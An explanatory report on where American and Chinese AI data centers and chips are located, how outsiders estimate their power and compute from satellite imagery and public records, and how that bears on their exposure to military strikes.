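# Where American and Chinese AI Compute Sits and How Exposed It Is to Military Strikes

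## How do outsiders know where AI compute is?

Outsiders locate AI compute using permits, news, company statements and satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the lack of a single public register listing all the sites. AI compute means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centers and power that keep them working. American companies have put much of theirs in Northern Virginia, Texas and several interior states, while Chinese companies increasingly build in inland areas such as Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Ningxia. A site's distance from coasts, borders and launch points affects which weapons could hit it, and attacks on data centers in 2026 made that a practical concern.

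### What an AI data center holds

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* describes a data center at its simplest as a building full of servers, storage devices and network equipment. An ordinary cloud data center hosts websites, company databases and video streams, while an AI data center holds chips designed for the calculations behind AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates for the largest sites, counts neighboring buildings with a shared operator or hardware owner as one data center, usually if they are less than about 10 km apart. Such a group is called a campus.

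Big AI sites are hard to hide because their large outdoor cooling units show up in satellite images. AI chips draw far more power in a given space than ordinary servers do. One rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*; a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips and release the heat through the outdoor units.

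AI chips are used for training, which builds a model, and inference, which uses the model to answer users. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10²⁶ calculations and a single chatbot answer at around 10¹⁴, so one run takes as much computation as a trillion answers. It is hard to tell from outside which kind of work chips are doing, and sometimes only a leak reveals it. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plan to train models on them.

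IT power is the electricity a data center can supply to its computers, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), excluding cooling and other overhead. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 GW of IT power but need about 20.4 GW in all, so a headline about a "one-gigawatt data center" can refer to either its IT power or its total power. Both totals for the 99 sites are capacities, and average use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

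The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures a site's computing capacity as its peak rate of 8-bit calculations divided by the peak rate of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ per second. Because it is based on theoretical peak rates, it doesn't reflect how well the chips work together in practice.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out three phases: find the site, collect evidence about it, and use that evidence to estimate its power and compute. Huawei's Horinger campus, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is a good example of this method because almost every number for it has to be inferred.

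Horinger was easy to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) records that bulldozers cleared the land in October 2023 after an official ceremony. In other cases the researchers start from a news report or a company announcement, or find one data center by chance while looking for another.

The evidence came mostly from commercial satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it has too few cooling towers for racks of powerful AI chips, which left four buildings with dense cooling equipment.

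A statistical model then converts cooling equipment into power. Epoch fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans. The conversion is short:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also remove. The result for the four buildings was 286 MW.

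Capacity is only an upper limit on what is operating, since racks may be empty and a finished building may not have opened. Applying the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76% reduces 286 MW to roughly 216 MW. Water vapor above a cooling tower and colored smears around moving fans suggested that three of the buildings were running, but the fourth showed no such signs. A local government notice put the fourth building's completion filing in late September 2026, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers. Excluding that building, the campus had 170 MW in operation.

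The last step, estimating chips from power, is the least certain because satellites can't see inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye looked at which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, then divided the available power by what each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is worth about 0.76 H100e, and the total for both chips is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. They checked the estimate against Huawei's sales and found that the site's 910Cs would be about 11% of all those sold by the end of March 2026, which is believable for a flagship site.

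American sites are usually better documented. Builders need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often contain blueprints and addresses. Researchers can also estimate a site's cooling capacity from its equipment. At a Google data center in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. This method can produce large errors, however. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, researchers first mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 GW, which is implausibly high for a building of that size. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Outsiders can therefore be nearly certain of a large campus's location and know its power fairly well, but they often have to make an educated guess about its chips.

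### Why megawatts flatter China

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of. Epoch's *Colossus 2* (2026) draws on a company filing that described the first cluster there as about 110,000 Nvidia processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch took that phrase to mean the servers' power and added 14% for the other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. At roughly 2.5 H100e per processor, the cluster amounted to 278,000 H100e, and more clusters followed.

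| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2, August 2026 estimate | Colossus 2, latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 1,246 MW |
| AI compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,475,000 H100e |
| H100e per MW | about 480 | about 1,180 | about 1,180 |
| Horinger's power as a share | – | 18% | 14% |
| Horinger's compute as a share | – | 7.3% | 5.5% |

Colossus 2 is about seven times the size of Horinger in power and about eighteen times in compute. Comparing their power alone therefore overstates the Chinese site's relative compute by a factor of about two and a half. Most of this difference comes from the chips, because a recent Nvidia chip does more than three times the work of a 910C but needs only about one and a half times the power.

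Cottier and Bye's headline figure is that Horinger has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's compute. That was right for the estimate they used, but Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, which *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed at about 946 MW in early November. The increase lowers Horinger's share to between 5 and 6%. Even at the top of its range, 141,000 H100e, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute.

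The factor of two and a half is more reliable than either total. Epoch derives Horinger's compute from its power, so an error in the cooling model would change both numbers but not their ratio. A wrong guess about the chips would change the factor, which also varies by site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another Inner Mongolia campus at 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, a factor of a little over two. The factor may grow at Horinger, where a building that Epoch expects to open in early 2028 would add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100e, less compute per megawatt than the buildings already running.

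### Counting every data center in the world

Epoch studies a limited number of sites closely. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) covered many more in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They needed locations to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions of AI data centers, so they compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers of all kinds from more than 27,000 pieces of public evidence, then tried to identify which ones run AI.

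Identifying AI sites is hard because operators rarely publish what a building is for. The researchers screened 451 candidates and found 181 with specific public evidence of AI use. They then used a machine-learning model to look for physical traits that those sites share, such as power capacity, rack density and liquid cooling, and reduced its findings to simple threshold rules. They tested each rule on facilities from companies that were not in the model's training data. A rule is informative if known AI sites are more common among the facilities it selects than in the test group as a whole.

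Facilities with firm evidence count in full. For borderline ones, the researchers repeated the sorting 5,000 times with some noise added. Each facility's weight is the fraction of runs in which it landed in the AI group, so a site that landed there in 3,000 runs would count for 0.6. They caution that this weight is neither a calibrated probability that the site runs AI nor the share of its electricity that AI uses.

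When the researchers lack enough evidence to classify a facility, they label it "unresolved" rather than non-AI. They don't count unresolved facilities toward the AI total, so a country whose operators disclose little will appear to have little AI compute.

### What the public record leaves out

Xie and colleagues find that the world had 13.8 GW of AI capacity in 2024, two thirds of it in the United States. They project 48.5 GW for 2030, with 35.3 GW in the United States and 2.5 GW in China, which is less than twice the 1.4 GW they project for the United Kingdom.

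Announced projects in a single Chinese region make that national total very hard to accept. DeepSeek's planned site in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab would reach roughly 1 GW, though The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that the company has not confirmed the plan. The energy company Envision opened a campus there in August 2026 with a planned total capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Together, these two sites would exceed the national total. The VNET campus, also in Ulanqab, had 221 MW of IT power in October 2026, and Epoch AI projects 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027.

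Some of the mismatch is legitimate, because Xie and colleagues discount projects that may never be finished, and a company's "planned capacity" may include cooling. Announcements also run ahead of construction. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that satellite images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Adding up press releases would therefore overstate China's compute. Still, the 2.5 GW figure seems to reflect what Chinese operators disclose much more than what they are building, so it is best treated as a minimum.

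Epoch's database is also incomplete. Epoch estimates that it covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the database more balanced, but permits are scarcer in many countries. Some standard Amazon buildings also have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

Small sites are the hardest to find in any country. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments might verify agreements on AI, estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW, as do at least several hundred other data centers. It puts a facility with 1,000 H100e at about 1 MW, with electricity use much like that of a large hospital or hotel. Hundreds of sites like these could together hold a meaningful amount of compute without appearing on any map.

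### The three parts of strike exposure

Strike exposure, as used here, has three parts: how much of a country's AI compute an adversary could reach, how few places hold it, and how much harm its loss would do. A country can be highly exposed in one of these ways and not in another. If its compute is scattered, it might lose little to any one attack even with every campus within range of some missile. A country with nearly all its compute out of range could still be badly hurt if the one campus within range is the one it most needs.

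Gaps in the public record affect estimates of reach and concentration differently. Reach depends on location, which is the best-known fact about large campuses, so estimates of their exposure to it are fairly reliable. Concentration depends on each region's share of the national total. If researchers miss many small, scattered sites, a country's compute will look more concentrated than it is, and if they miss a few giant campuses in one province, it will look less concentrated. Researchers could be making both mistakes about China at once.

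Outsiders have the most trouble judging how much the loss of a site would matter, because that depends on who uses the chips and for what. Epoch can name three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI itself, the coding company Cursor and the AI developer Anthropic. It can say only that the chips at the VNET campus in Ulanqab possibly belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

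## Where is American AI compute?

Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, but the five largest AI sites are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Epoch AI's directory of 99 AI data centers lists 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

### Northern Virginia

Most of Northern Virginia's data centers are in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties, just outside Washington, D.C. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit for the state legislature, put the power use of all Virginia's data centers at about 5,050 MW. Those three counties had 80% of the industry, which implies roughly 4 GW, and Loudoun alone had about half. The property firm CBRE's *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026) gives a similar figure for Northern Virginia of 4,040 MW at the end of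 2025, almost three times the figure for Atlanta, the next largest market in North America.

Northern Virginia's share of the world's hyperscale capacity has been falling. Hyperscale data centers are the very large ones that companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own or rent. GlobeSt's *Where the Hyperscale Data Centers Are* (2024) gave Northern Virginia's share as 15%. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) gave Northern Virginia and Beijing a combined 17% in August 2026, which Oladimeji's *20 Markets Hold 60% Of Hyperscale Data Center Capacity* (2026) splits into 11% for Northern Virginia and 6% for Beijing. Northern Virginia's capacity was still growing, but capacity elsewhere grew faster.

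These percentages cover all hyperscale capacity, including ordinary cloud services. The headline of TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* wrongly describes the 20 places in this ranking as "AI data centers". Synergy ranked states and metropolitan areas by their total hyperscale capacity.

JLARC traces the region's data-center industry to data-processing companies and laboratories that settled near Washington in the mid-20th century to work for the federal government. In the 1990s, the region gained an internet exchange point, where networks hand traffic to one another, and AOL, then a major dial-up internet provider, laid a huge fiber network around its headquarters in Loudoun County. NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’* reports that the 2008 housing crash cost Loudoun a third of its tax base, after which the county's development director sought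 out data-center companies and could offer them empty buildings, unused fiber and approval within six months. Virginia added a sales-tax exemption, which saved the industry $1.9 billion in 2025. Companies could also exchange data faster when their servers were close together, so each arrival made the area more attractive to the next.

Most of this capacity still seems to serve the general cloud. Xie and colleagues find 1.8 GW of AI capacity in Virginia in 2024, a little over a third of JLARC's total for the state. AI's share is probably lower, because a building that mixes AI with other work can count in full toward the 1.8 GW, and because that figure measures capacity while JLARC's measures peak use. CBRE also attributes the region's recent growth mainly to cloud customers, and contrasts it with newer American hubs where AI training is a bigger part of the business. A cloud customer such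 as a bank processing payments wants its servers nearby, but training can go almost anywhere with enough power because no user is waiting for an instant reply.

Far more capacity is under contract in Virginia than is running. Dominion Energy, the state's main utility, had data-center contracts for 47 GW in July 2025. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data-center practice, broke that number down in a letter to the regional grid operator:

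| Stage of contract | Capacity | What the developer has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering study | 30.1 GW | A $250,000 deposit, with no duty to go further |
| Construction | 7.1 GW | Repaying Dominion's costs if the project is canceled |
| Electric service | 9.8 GW | A full supply contract with collateral |

Dominion's data centers drew a combined 4 GW at the 2025 peak, less than half of what its firmest contracts alone allow. The company forecasts 16.6 GW of data-center demand by 2046. *Dominion Pockets Profits During Proposed Sale* (Tucker 2026) reports a newer total of 53.8 GW as demand, but this is also a contract total.

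Building in the old core of the region has also become harder. Only 21.5 MW of the space in CBRE's count was available at the end of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Virginia’s AI Data Center Gravy Train Shows Signs of Slowing* reports that Loudoun now requires county approval for new data centers. In Prince William County, developers abandoned the Digital Gateway in 2026 after residents defeated its zoning in court. The 2,100-acre project would have been the largest data-center campus in the world. Virginia Business, using CoStar property data, reports that Loudoun has 58% of Virginia's operating data centers but only 16% of the proposed ones.

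### Does 70% of internet traffic pass through Virginia?

The claim that 70% of the world's internet traffic flows through Northern Virginia is almost certainly false. Officials and journalists have long repeated it, and it still appears, for instance in the title of HSToday's *Northern Virginia’s Data Center Alley Processes 70% of Global Internet Traffic*.

Stronge (2019), in *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?*, tested the claim in its title with data from TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm. Total traffic is hard to measure, so Stronge used other measures that should be very high if the claim were true. The Washington area had about 9% of the international internet capacity of the United States, and Northern Virginia had 9% of the country's data centers. The region's largest share was 30 to 40% of the country's cloud availability zones, the separate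 clusters of data centers within a cloud provider's network. Only 23% of the world's international internet capacity connected to the United States, so the claim would fail even if all of those connections ended in Virginia.

International capacity is an imperfect measure of traffic because it leaves out traffic that stays inside one country. Including that traffic wouldn't support the claim, though, because a video streamed from a server in India to someone in India doesn't need to cross an ocean.

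Stronge told Cardinal News, a Virginia outlet, in 2025 that the evidence against the claim had grown stronger. The American share of international bandwidth use had fallen from 30% in 2019 to 25% in 2024, and Miami, New York and Los Angeles each had more international circuits than Washington. JLARC's chief analyst told the outlet that the auditors had deliberately left the 70% figure out of their report.

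Nobody seems to know where the number came from. LIRNEasia's *Physical underpinnings of the Internet* quotes an article that found it in Loudoun County's marketing materials. A local chamber of commerce cites Virginia's economic development agency for it, but the agency doesn't know its origin. A marketing executive at a data-center company in the region admitted to Data Center Knowledge that "it actually can't be proven." The best guess is that it was true in the 1990s, when AOL dominated the online world. Even then, it would have described the routes data takes, which are a poor guide to where AI chips are.

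### Texas

Texas has the most sites in Epoch AI's directory. Its hyperscale capacity grew by 71% in the year to August 2026, compared with 36% worldwide, according to Synergy. The state's largest operating AI campus is Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. The campus has 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100 equivalents.

Most of Texas gets its electricity from a grid almost entirely separate from those of neighboring states. Griessel (2026), in *Texas Has A Power Grid Unlike Any Other State*, reports that demand on this grid reached a record 91.1 GW in July 2026. Developers were requesting more than five times that much power for proposed projects, about 90% of it for data centers. The data center requests total over 400 GW, about twenty times the combined power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory. Developers will never build most of this, and many of the proposals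 have no funding. Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026), in *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they're going*, found at least 248 data centers in planning.

Texas is now trying to separate real data-center projects from speculative ones. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-center request to connect to the grid. Developers who fail to disclose their ownership, finances and water use could lose access to the grid (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). As of November, approvals for new large data centers were on hold until the audit ends.

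Because Texas has a separate grid, it can import little power in an emergency. This contributed significantly to the state's blackout during Winter Storm Uri in 2021, the largest controlled blackout in American history. A 2025 state law allows mandatory shutdowns of data centers in a similar emergency. Many developers plan to generate their own electricity instead. Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation at Texas AI data centers to grow from almost nothing in 2024 to 5.3 GW in 2030, slightly more than half of the capacity they expect the state to add.

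Sources disagree somewhat about how well Texas can cope with data-center demand. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide each region's projected data-center demand in 2030 by its total generating capacity. Texas scores below 0.10 on this index and Virginia between 0.20 and 0.30, so Texas appears to have much more room. But they also credit Texas with connecting new customers efficiently, which is hard to reconcile with a frozen queue. Their model also uses expansion rates of 15 to 35% for six companies, well below the 71% growth Synergy recorded in Texas in a single year.

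### The largest campuses

The five largest operating campuses together have 4.4 GW of IT power, slightly more than CBRE's figure for the entire Northern Virginia market. Three other sites will be among the largest if their owners finish them. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, and a dash means the site is not among the five largest by planned capacity.

| Campus | State | Company | Running in late November 2026 | Planned |
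|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | – |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Microsoft | under 636 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
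| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | OpenAI | under 636 MW | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion | Louisiana | Meta | under 636 MW | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

Ranking the sites by compute changes the order somewhat. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about 818,000 H100e, a fifth less than Abilene, because Amazon's own Trainium chips do less work per megawatt than the recent Nvidia chips at Abilene. Even so, New Carlisle seems to have more computing power than all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026).

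Plans slip even when construction is well under way. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the five campuses now at the top of the table would probably each pass 1 GW of total power by July 2026. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. At that ratio, Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene have passed 1 GW, while Prometheus is at roughly 0.9 GW and Fairwater Atlanta at 0.8 GW. Both shortfalls are within Epoch AI's margin of error, so one or both sites may have passed 1 GW too.

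Google's compute is easy to overlook in this ranking because the company spreads it over neighboring campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a list by the research firm SemiAnalysis that groups campuses that can share a training run. Google had the top two places, with one cluster around Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, and another around Columbus, Ohio. The Columbus sites had more than 1 GW of capacity, but only about 500 MW was for AI. In August 2024, Google's site at Papillion, near Omaha, was the largest AI data center by compute in Epoch AI's records, with about 80,000 H100e. Fairwater Atlanta, fifth in the table, now has more than nine times as much.

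### The shift from Virginia to Texas and Louisiana

Xie and colleagues give AI capacity by state for 2024, along with a projection for 2030 that relies on published expansion plans.

| | 2024 | Share of US | 2030, projected | Share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.9 GW | 21% | 12.1 GW | 34% |
| Virginia | 1.8 GW | 20% | 3.0 GW | 8% |
| Tennessee | 1.1 GW | 12% | below 3.0 GW | – |
| Louisiana | near zero | – | 3.8 GW | 11% |
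| Pennsylvania | below 1.1 GW | – | 3.6 GW | 10% |
| United States | 9.2 GW | 100% | 35.3 GW | 100% |

Virginia's AI capacity keeps growing in this projection, but its share of the national total falls by more than half. Texas, which was barely ahead of Virginia in 2024, ends up with four times as much capacity as Virginia.

Even the 2024 column overstates what was running. AI data centers in Texas used 5.8 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, which averages about 0.66 GW, a third of the 1.9 GW in the table. New sites take time to fill with servers, and few run at full capacity. The Tennessee number is especially hard to explain. Colossus 1 in Memphis had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, more than any other site in the world. At a rough rate of 10 MW per 10,000 H100e, it would have drawn only about 100 MW.

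The 2030 column depends heavily on a few projects. Four campuses account for 10.1 GW of it: Project Matador and Stargate Abilene in Texas, Hyperion in Louisiana, and Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania, whose operator is still undisclosed. Epoch AI, which includes a site only when construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, lists neither Matador nor Wildcat Ridge among its five largest planned sites. Its list has big campuses in Wisconsin and New Mexico, which are not among Xie and colleagues' top four states. Texas would probably stay first whichever projects fail, since it leads Louisiana by 8.3 GW. The order behind it is much less certain, and Louisiana's place depends largely on whether Meta finishes Hyperion.

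The shift inland is clearer than the ranking. Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* (2026) reports that Texas and the Midwest had 33% of the country's running hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025 but will have 53% of the capacity still to come. These figures include ordinary cloud computing, so the move away from the coasts isn't confined to AI.

Companies are moving mainly because they want power quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW American data center and found that a one-year delay would cost about $550 million over its lifetime, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. It therefore makes financial sense for a developer to pay more for power in a place that can supply it a year sooner. In the same model, the American states with the shortest timelines are those with favorable rules,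 such as Texas. At Abilene, OpenAI had the first 147 MW running in thirteen months. On-site gas can shorten the wait further. Xie and colleagues note that developers can install turbines within weeks, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

A gigawatt campus also needs a lot of land, and one developer told Virginia Business that it's impossible to find 500 acres to build on in Loudoun. Training doesn't have to be close to users, so companies lose little by building in a rural parish in Louisiana instead.

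### American-owned compute abroad

The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The remaining quarter includes compute owned by China and other countries as well as by American companies, so American companies must have far less compute abroad than at home. Synergy's April 2026 figures cover 21 large cloud and internet companies, some of them Chinese. The United States had 43% of these companies' running hyperscale data centers but 54% of those in the pipeline.

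The Gulf attracts the most attention because of how much American companies might build there. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centers for the most advanced AI, and OpenAI has a Stargate project in the Emirates. Amazon already had cloud data centers in the region, and Iranian drones damaged three of them in March 2026.

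Public data gives only rough upper limits on AI compute in the Gulf. The fifth-largest site in Epoch AI's directory has 636 MW running, and none of the top five is in the Gulf, so any Gulf site it lists has less than that. Xie and colleagues project that the United Kingdom will rank third among countries in 2030 with 1.4 GW, so they expect less in either the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, regardless of who owns it. Their method discounts uncertain projects and misses poorly documented ones, so governments and companies may hope to build much more.

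Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the Gulf's attractions as cheap energy, permissive rules on where to build, and sovereign wealth funds willing to invest in AI companies that need the money. Building in America can also be difficult, since some counties have temporarily banned new data centers and several states are considering doing the same. Chips that answer users' questions work better near those users, which would be a reason to put some compute in the Gulf even without these advantages.

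Speed is another advantage of building in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the Emirates, compared with 24 months in the United States. This small difference helped the Emirates rank first among the ten countries in their model, before they adjusted for the effects of the war with Iran.

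## Where is Chinese AI compute?

China is building much of its new AI compute in Inner Mongolia, a few hours' drive from Beijing. Many of its existing data centers are near Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and Chinese companies rent large numbers of chips abroad. Since 2022 the government has tried to move data processing inland through its East Data West Computing program.

### How East Data West Computing works

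*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the "Eastern Data, Western Compute" program as the fourth of China's national transfer projects, after earlier ones for water, electricity and gas. China started the program because its computers and power were concentrated in different regions. In 2022 the east had 80% of the country's compute, while the west had 70% of its renewable energy, according to *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* (Irene and Nick, ChinaTalk).

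Planners designated eight hubs, containing ten clusters where companies were supposed to build data centers. Three hubs are in the east, around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* counts the other five as western: Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Only four are remote, since the Chengdu-Chongqing hub is around the two biggest cities in western China.

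Under the plan, eastern data centers handle requests that need an immediate response, such as those from self-driving cars, while storage and model training move west. New data centers in Inner Mongolia must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, a Bloomberg story in The Star.

How far west a computing job can go depends on latency, the time a signal takes to travel. The government's target was less than 20 milliseconds (ms). Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a signal making a round trip in 20 ms can cover at most 2,000 km of cable each way, and somewhat less because network equipment adds delay. In 2024 an official said that links between eastern and western hubs generally met the target, according to China Services Info. China Daily (2026) reports a latency of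 10 ms between the central city of Wuhan and all eight hubs.

A delay of 20 ms makes no difference to a training run, and a person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice it. Cost can be a bigger obstacle. Hanso reports that a private one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75% of the total cost of some computing jobs. Routes are also indirect. Data leaving Qingyang, in Gansu, goes west to Lanzhou and then southeast to Xi'an before heading for the coast.

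### Did the compute move west?

Irene and Nick argue that Chinese AI compute mostly didn't move west. They cite a government research institute's 2025 ranking of provinces, in which three eastern provinces, Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, came first, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. In their view, Chinese companies, like companies elsewhere, build on cheaper land just outside the big cities. Cheap western electricity doesn't change this much, because chips and construction cost far more than power. They cite an estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the cost of a 400 MW facility over three years.

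That ranking is already out of date for Inner Mongolia. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, reaching 363,000 petaflops by August 2026 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations per second). Irene and Nick's explanation still fits this growth quite well, since Inner Mongolia has the western hub nearest to Beijing.

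The table combines Hanso's figures for 2024 with later official ones. A dash means that these sources give no figure.

| Hub | Clusters | Petaflops in 2024 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei (eastern) | Zhangjiakou | 22,800 in Zhangjiakou | – |
| Yangtze River Delta (eastern) | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | – | – |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao (eastern) | Shaoguan | 50,600 in Shaoguan | – |
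| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 18,000 | – |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55,000 | 92,600 in September 2025 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50,000 in Qingyang | – |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31,000 | – |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50,600 | 363,000 in August 2026 |

The 2024 column is a poor basis for ranking the hubs. Ningxia's figure is for 16-bit calculations and Zhangjiakou's is for 32-bit ones, which take chips longer. For most of the other hubs, the precision isn't given. Inner Mongolia's figure is also suspicious. It is identical to Shaoguan's, and the growth Xinhua has reported since then implies a total of over 90,000 in late 2024.

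### Inner Mongolia

Nearly all of Inner Mongolia's compute is in two neighboring cities, Hohhot and Ulanqab. The program's "Horinger cluster" includes data centers in both cities, but Horinger New Area is a district of Hohhot, where Huawei has the campus that Epoch AI measured from satellite images. In August 2026 the New Area had 62 computing centers with 150,000 petaflops, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Ulanqab had 190,000 petaflops by the end of that month, according to People's Daily's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia* (2026). Together, the New Area and Ulanqab have over 90% of the regional total.

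If the officials' petaflops measure 16-bit calculations, all of Inner Mongolia has around 370,000 H100e, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 alone. An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16 bits, half its 8-bit speed. Officials must be counting 16-bit calculations unless Epoch's estimate for the VNET campus in Ulanqab is far too high. That estimate, 123,000 H100e, equals 243,000 petaflops of 8-bit calculations, which is more than officials report for the whole city.

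Even on this reading, the VNET campus would have almost two thirds of Ulanqab's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Caixin Global's report that Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centers. Alibaba may have many ordinary cloud servers there, or the official total may be too low.

Officials say AI accounts for more than 90% of computing capacity in Ulanqab and 95% in Horinger New Area, measured in calculations per second. AI chips perform so many more calculations than ordinary processors that a city could have a high AI share even if most of its racks were doing something else. Ulanqab's electricity use suggests this may be happening there. Caixin Global reports that the city's internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 MW. If all its AI chips were as efficient as those on the VNET campus, the city's 190,000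 petaflops would need only about 345 MW. Cooling and older chips explain part of the gap, and storage and general cloud servers probably explain much of the rest.

#### Operators, prices and distance

Alibaba, Huawei, Apple, ByteDance and the video company Kuaishou have a presence in Ulanqab. Hohhot has Huawei, the three state telecom carriers and several national banks. The Next Web reports that electricity for China Mobile's AI center in Hohhot cost about 290 million yuan in 2025. At the local price of 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that means the center drew an average of about 92 MW.

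Electricity in Ulanqab costs between 0.30 and 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about five US cents. Caixin Global reports that a one-gigawatt data center can save 5 billion yuan a year by locating there. A site that size uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it would save that much only if electricity elsewhere cost well over twice as much as in Ulanqab. Even if Caixin's figure is right, the saving is about $740 million a year, or 2% of the roughly $38 billion that a gigawatt of IT power would cost at the VNET campus's prices. This supports Irene and Nick's point that cheap electricity alone can't explain the move.

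The availability of electricity may be a better explanation. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin that the bottleneck for data centers had moved from processors to storage and then to power supply. Ulanqab has plenty of wind and solar power, and outdoor air can cool its servers for nearly ten months of the year.

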